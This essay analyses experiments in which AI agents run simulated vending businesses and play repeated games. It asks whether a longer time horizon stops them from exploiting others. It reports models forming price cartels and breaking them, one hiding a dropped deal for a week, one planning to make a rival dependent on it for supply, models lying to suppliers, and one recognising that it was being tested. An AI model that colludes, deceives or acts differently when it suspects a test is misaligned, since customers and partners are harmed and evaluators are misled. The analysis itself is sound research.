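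Claude Fable 5 made the clearest plan, which was to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes its reasoning about "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". The first sales were profitable, but the plan's main benefit was the power to influence the rival's prices later. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs described similar conduct by another Anthropic model, Mythos, in Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*.

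Other agents gave up a shared high price almost at once. Reece (2026), quoting a TechCrunch report on his blog, describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 each paid $1.50 for a bottled drink. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. As soon as the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14.

Under the simple model, the cut looks short-sighted. At the agreed price, a third of the market yields about 22 cents of profit per customer across all the machines. Undercutting raises that to 64 cents if every customer switches. The extra 42 cents equals about two days' profit from keeping to the deal, so with months left to run, a permanent price war would cost Sol far more than the cut gained.

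Sol may not have expected a permanent price war. If the rivals sold at cost for a few days and then returned to the shared price, two days of punishment would only just cancel the gain even for an agent that did not discount, and three days would outweigh it only if d were at least about 0.8. With such forgiving rivals, repeated betrayal is profitable even for fairly patient agents. The one-cent difference may also have been too small to attract every customer or provoke a response.

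The rivals seem to have been forgiving. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) counts 11 agreements broken by Claude Opus 5, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3. Claude Opus 5 could hardly have broken that many unless the others kept making new deals with it. TechFeed also reports that Claude Opus 5 concealed for a week that it had dropped a deal. With three sellers, a week's concealment raises the daily threshold from 0.67 to 0.94, which corresponds to an effective horizon of about 18 days. An agent that valued the whole year equally would still have kept to the deal until the last week, if it trusted its partners to do the same.

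Breaking deals did not clearly earn agents more money. Claude Opus 5, which broke deals most often, finished second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. The $11,182 balance that Vending Times reports for Claude Opus 5 in this contest is actually the average it earned when it ran a machine alone.

A comparison between two Claude versions suggests that the length of the game did not determine whether an agent colluded. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. Andon Labs reports that Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times in its four games and rejected it every time. Both versions had the same goal and a year to run. The difference probably lies in what the models treat as acceptable, though they also faced different rivals.

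### The case that exploitation is short-sighted

The low scores of some exploiters give some support to the view that longer horizons restrain exploitation. Five GPT-5.2 agents ordered the expensive meal every time and earned 2 points each per round, or 20 over ten rounds. If they had all ordered the cheap meal, they would have earned 3 per round, or 30 in total. With these payoffs, ordering the cheap meal is worthwhile against Grim partners when the discount factor d is at least 3.8/4.8, or about 0.79, which is an effective horizon of less than five rounds. Agents that looked that far ahead and trusted each other would have had no reason to exploit anyone.

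Other experiments support the same view. In the tournaments, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated readily when the game would probably continue and almost never when it would probably stop. In *CoopEval*, repeated play with the same partner raised the average score well above the single-round score. In *When Agents Lie*, the rate of broken promises fell, which is consistent with agents becoming more honest once they saw how others responded. However, Claude and GPT-5.2 kept ordering the expensive meal in their mixed groups. By the fourth round they announced this order truthfully, and their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, but their payoffs stayed at 2.

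The vending results show that a long-running business can succeed without deceit. GPT-6 Astra made the most money of the models in the table and never lied. GPT-5.5 won an arena round by offering lower prices, according to Sources. But more honest models did not generally earn more. GPT-6 Sol lied and came second, while Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. The models also differ in skill, so their balances cannot show whether honesty increases profit.

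The argument is strongest for victims who can respond. A supplier can refuse the next order, and a fellow diner can order the expensive meal next time. But a vending machine customer can do little about a refused refund, and buyers can punish a cartel only by going elsewhere. Patient sellers in a cartel are less likely to betray one another, so buyers would be better off if the sellers were short-sighted. When Sol betrayed its rivals, they lost some business and its customers saved a cent.

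Newer models' behaviour may also be harder to interpret because they recognise the simulation. Claude Fable 5.2 finished only 12th in Vending-Bench 2, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (*AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12*, 2026). It identified the task as a test and recalled details of the benchmark's paper. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and its trading partners as possibly fake. It also placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discount.

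Small orders can suggest either a short horizon or distrust of the supplier. Buying in bulk costs more today but saves money over the following weeks, so an impatient agent might avoid it. But an agent that suspects the supplier is a trap also has good reason to risk little money, whatever its horizon. The same suspicion could make the agent more honest than it would be in a real business, or less honest if it decides that no real person can be hurt.

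Andon Labs could test the role of the horizon by varying only the length of the run and whether suppliers share information about the agent. In one set of runs, suppliers would tell each other what they had learned and refuse to deal with an agent they had caught lying. In the other set, they would never share information. Some runs would last a month and others a year, and the agent would know the length of its run.

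If longer horizons restrain exploitation, agents should lie less in year-long runs than in short ones when suppliers share information, and lie more as the last day approaches. When suppliers never share information, a calculating agent should lie at least as much in a long run as in a short one, because an invented quote can save money on more orders. An agent that lied equally often in all four conditions would probably be following a bargaining habit, and one that never lied would be following an honesty rule that does not depend on how long the business lasts.
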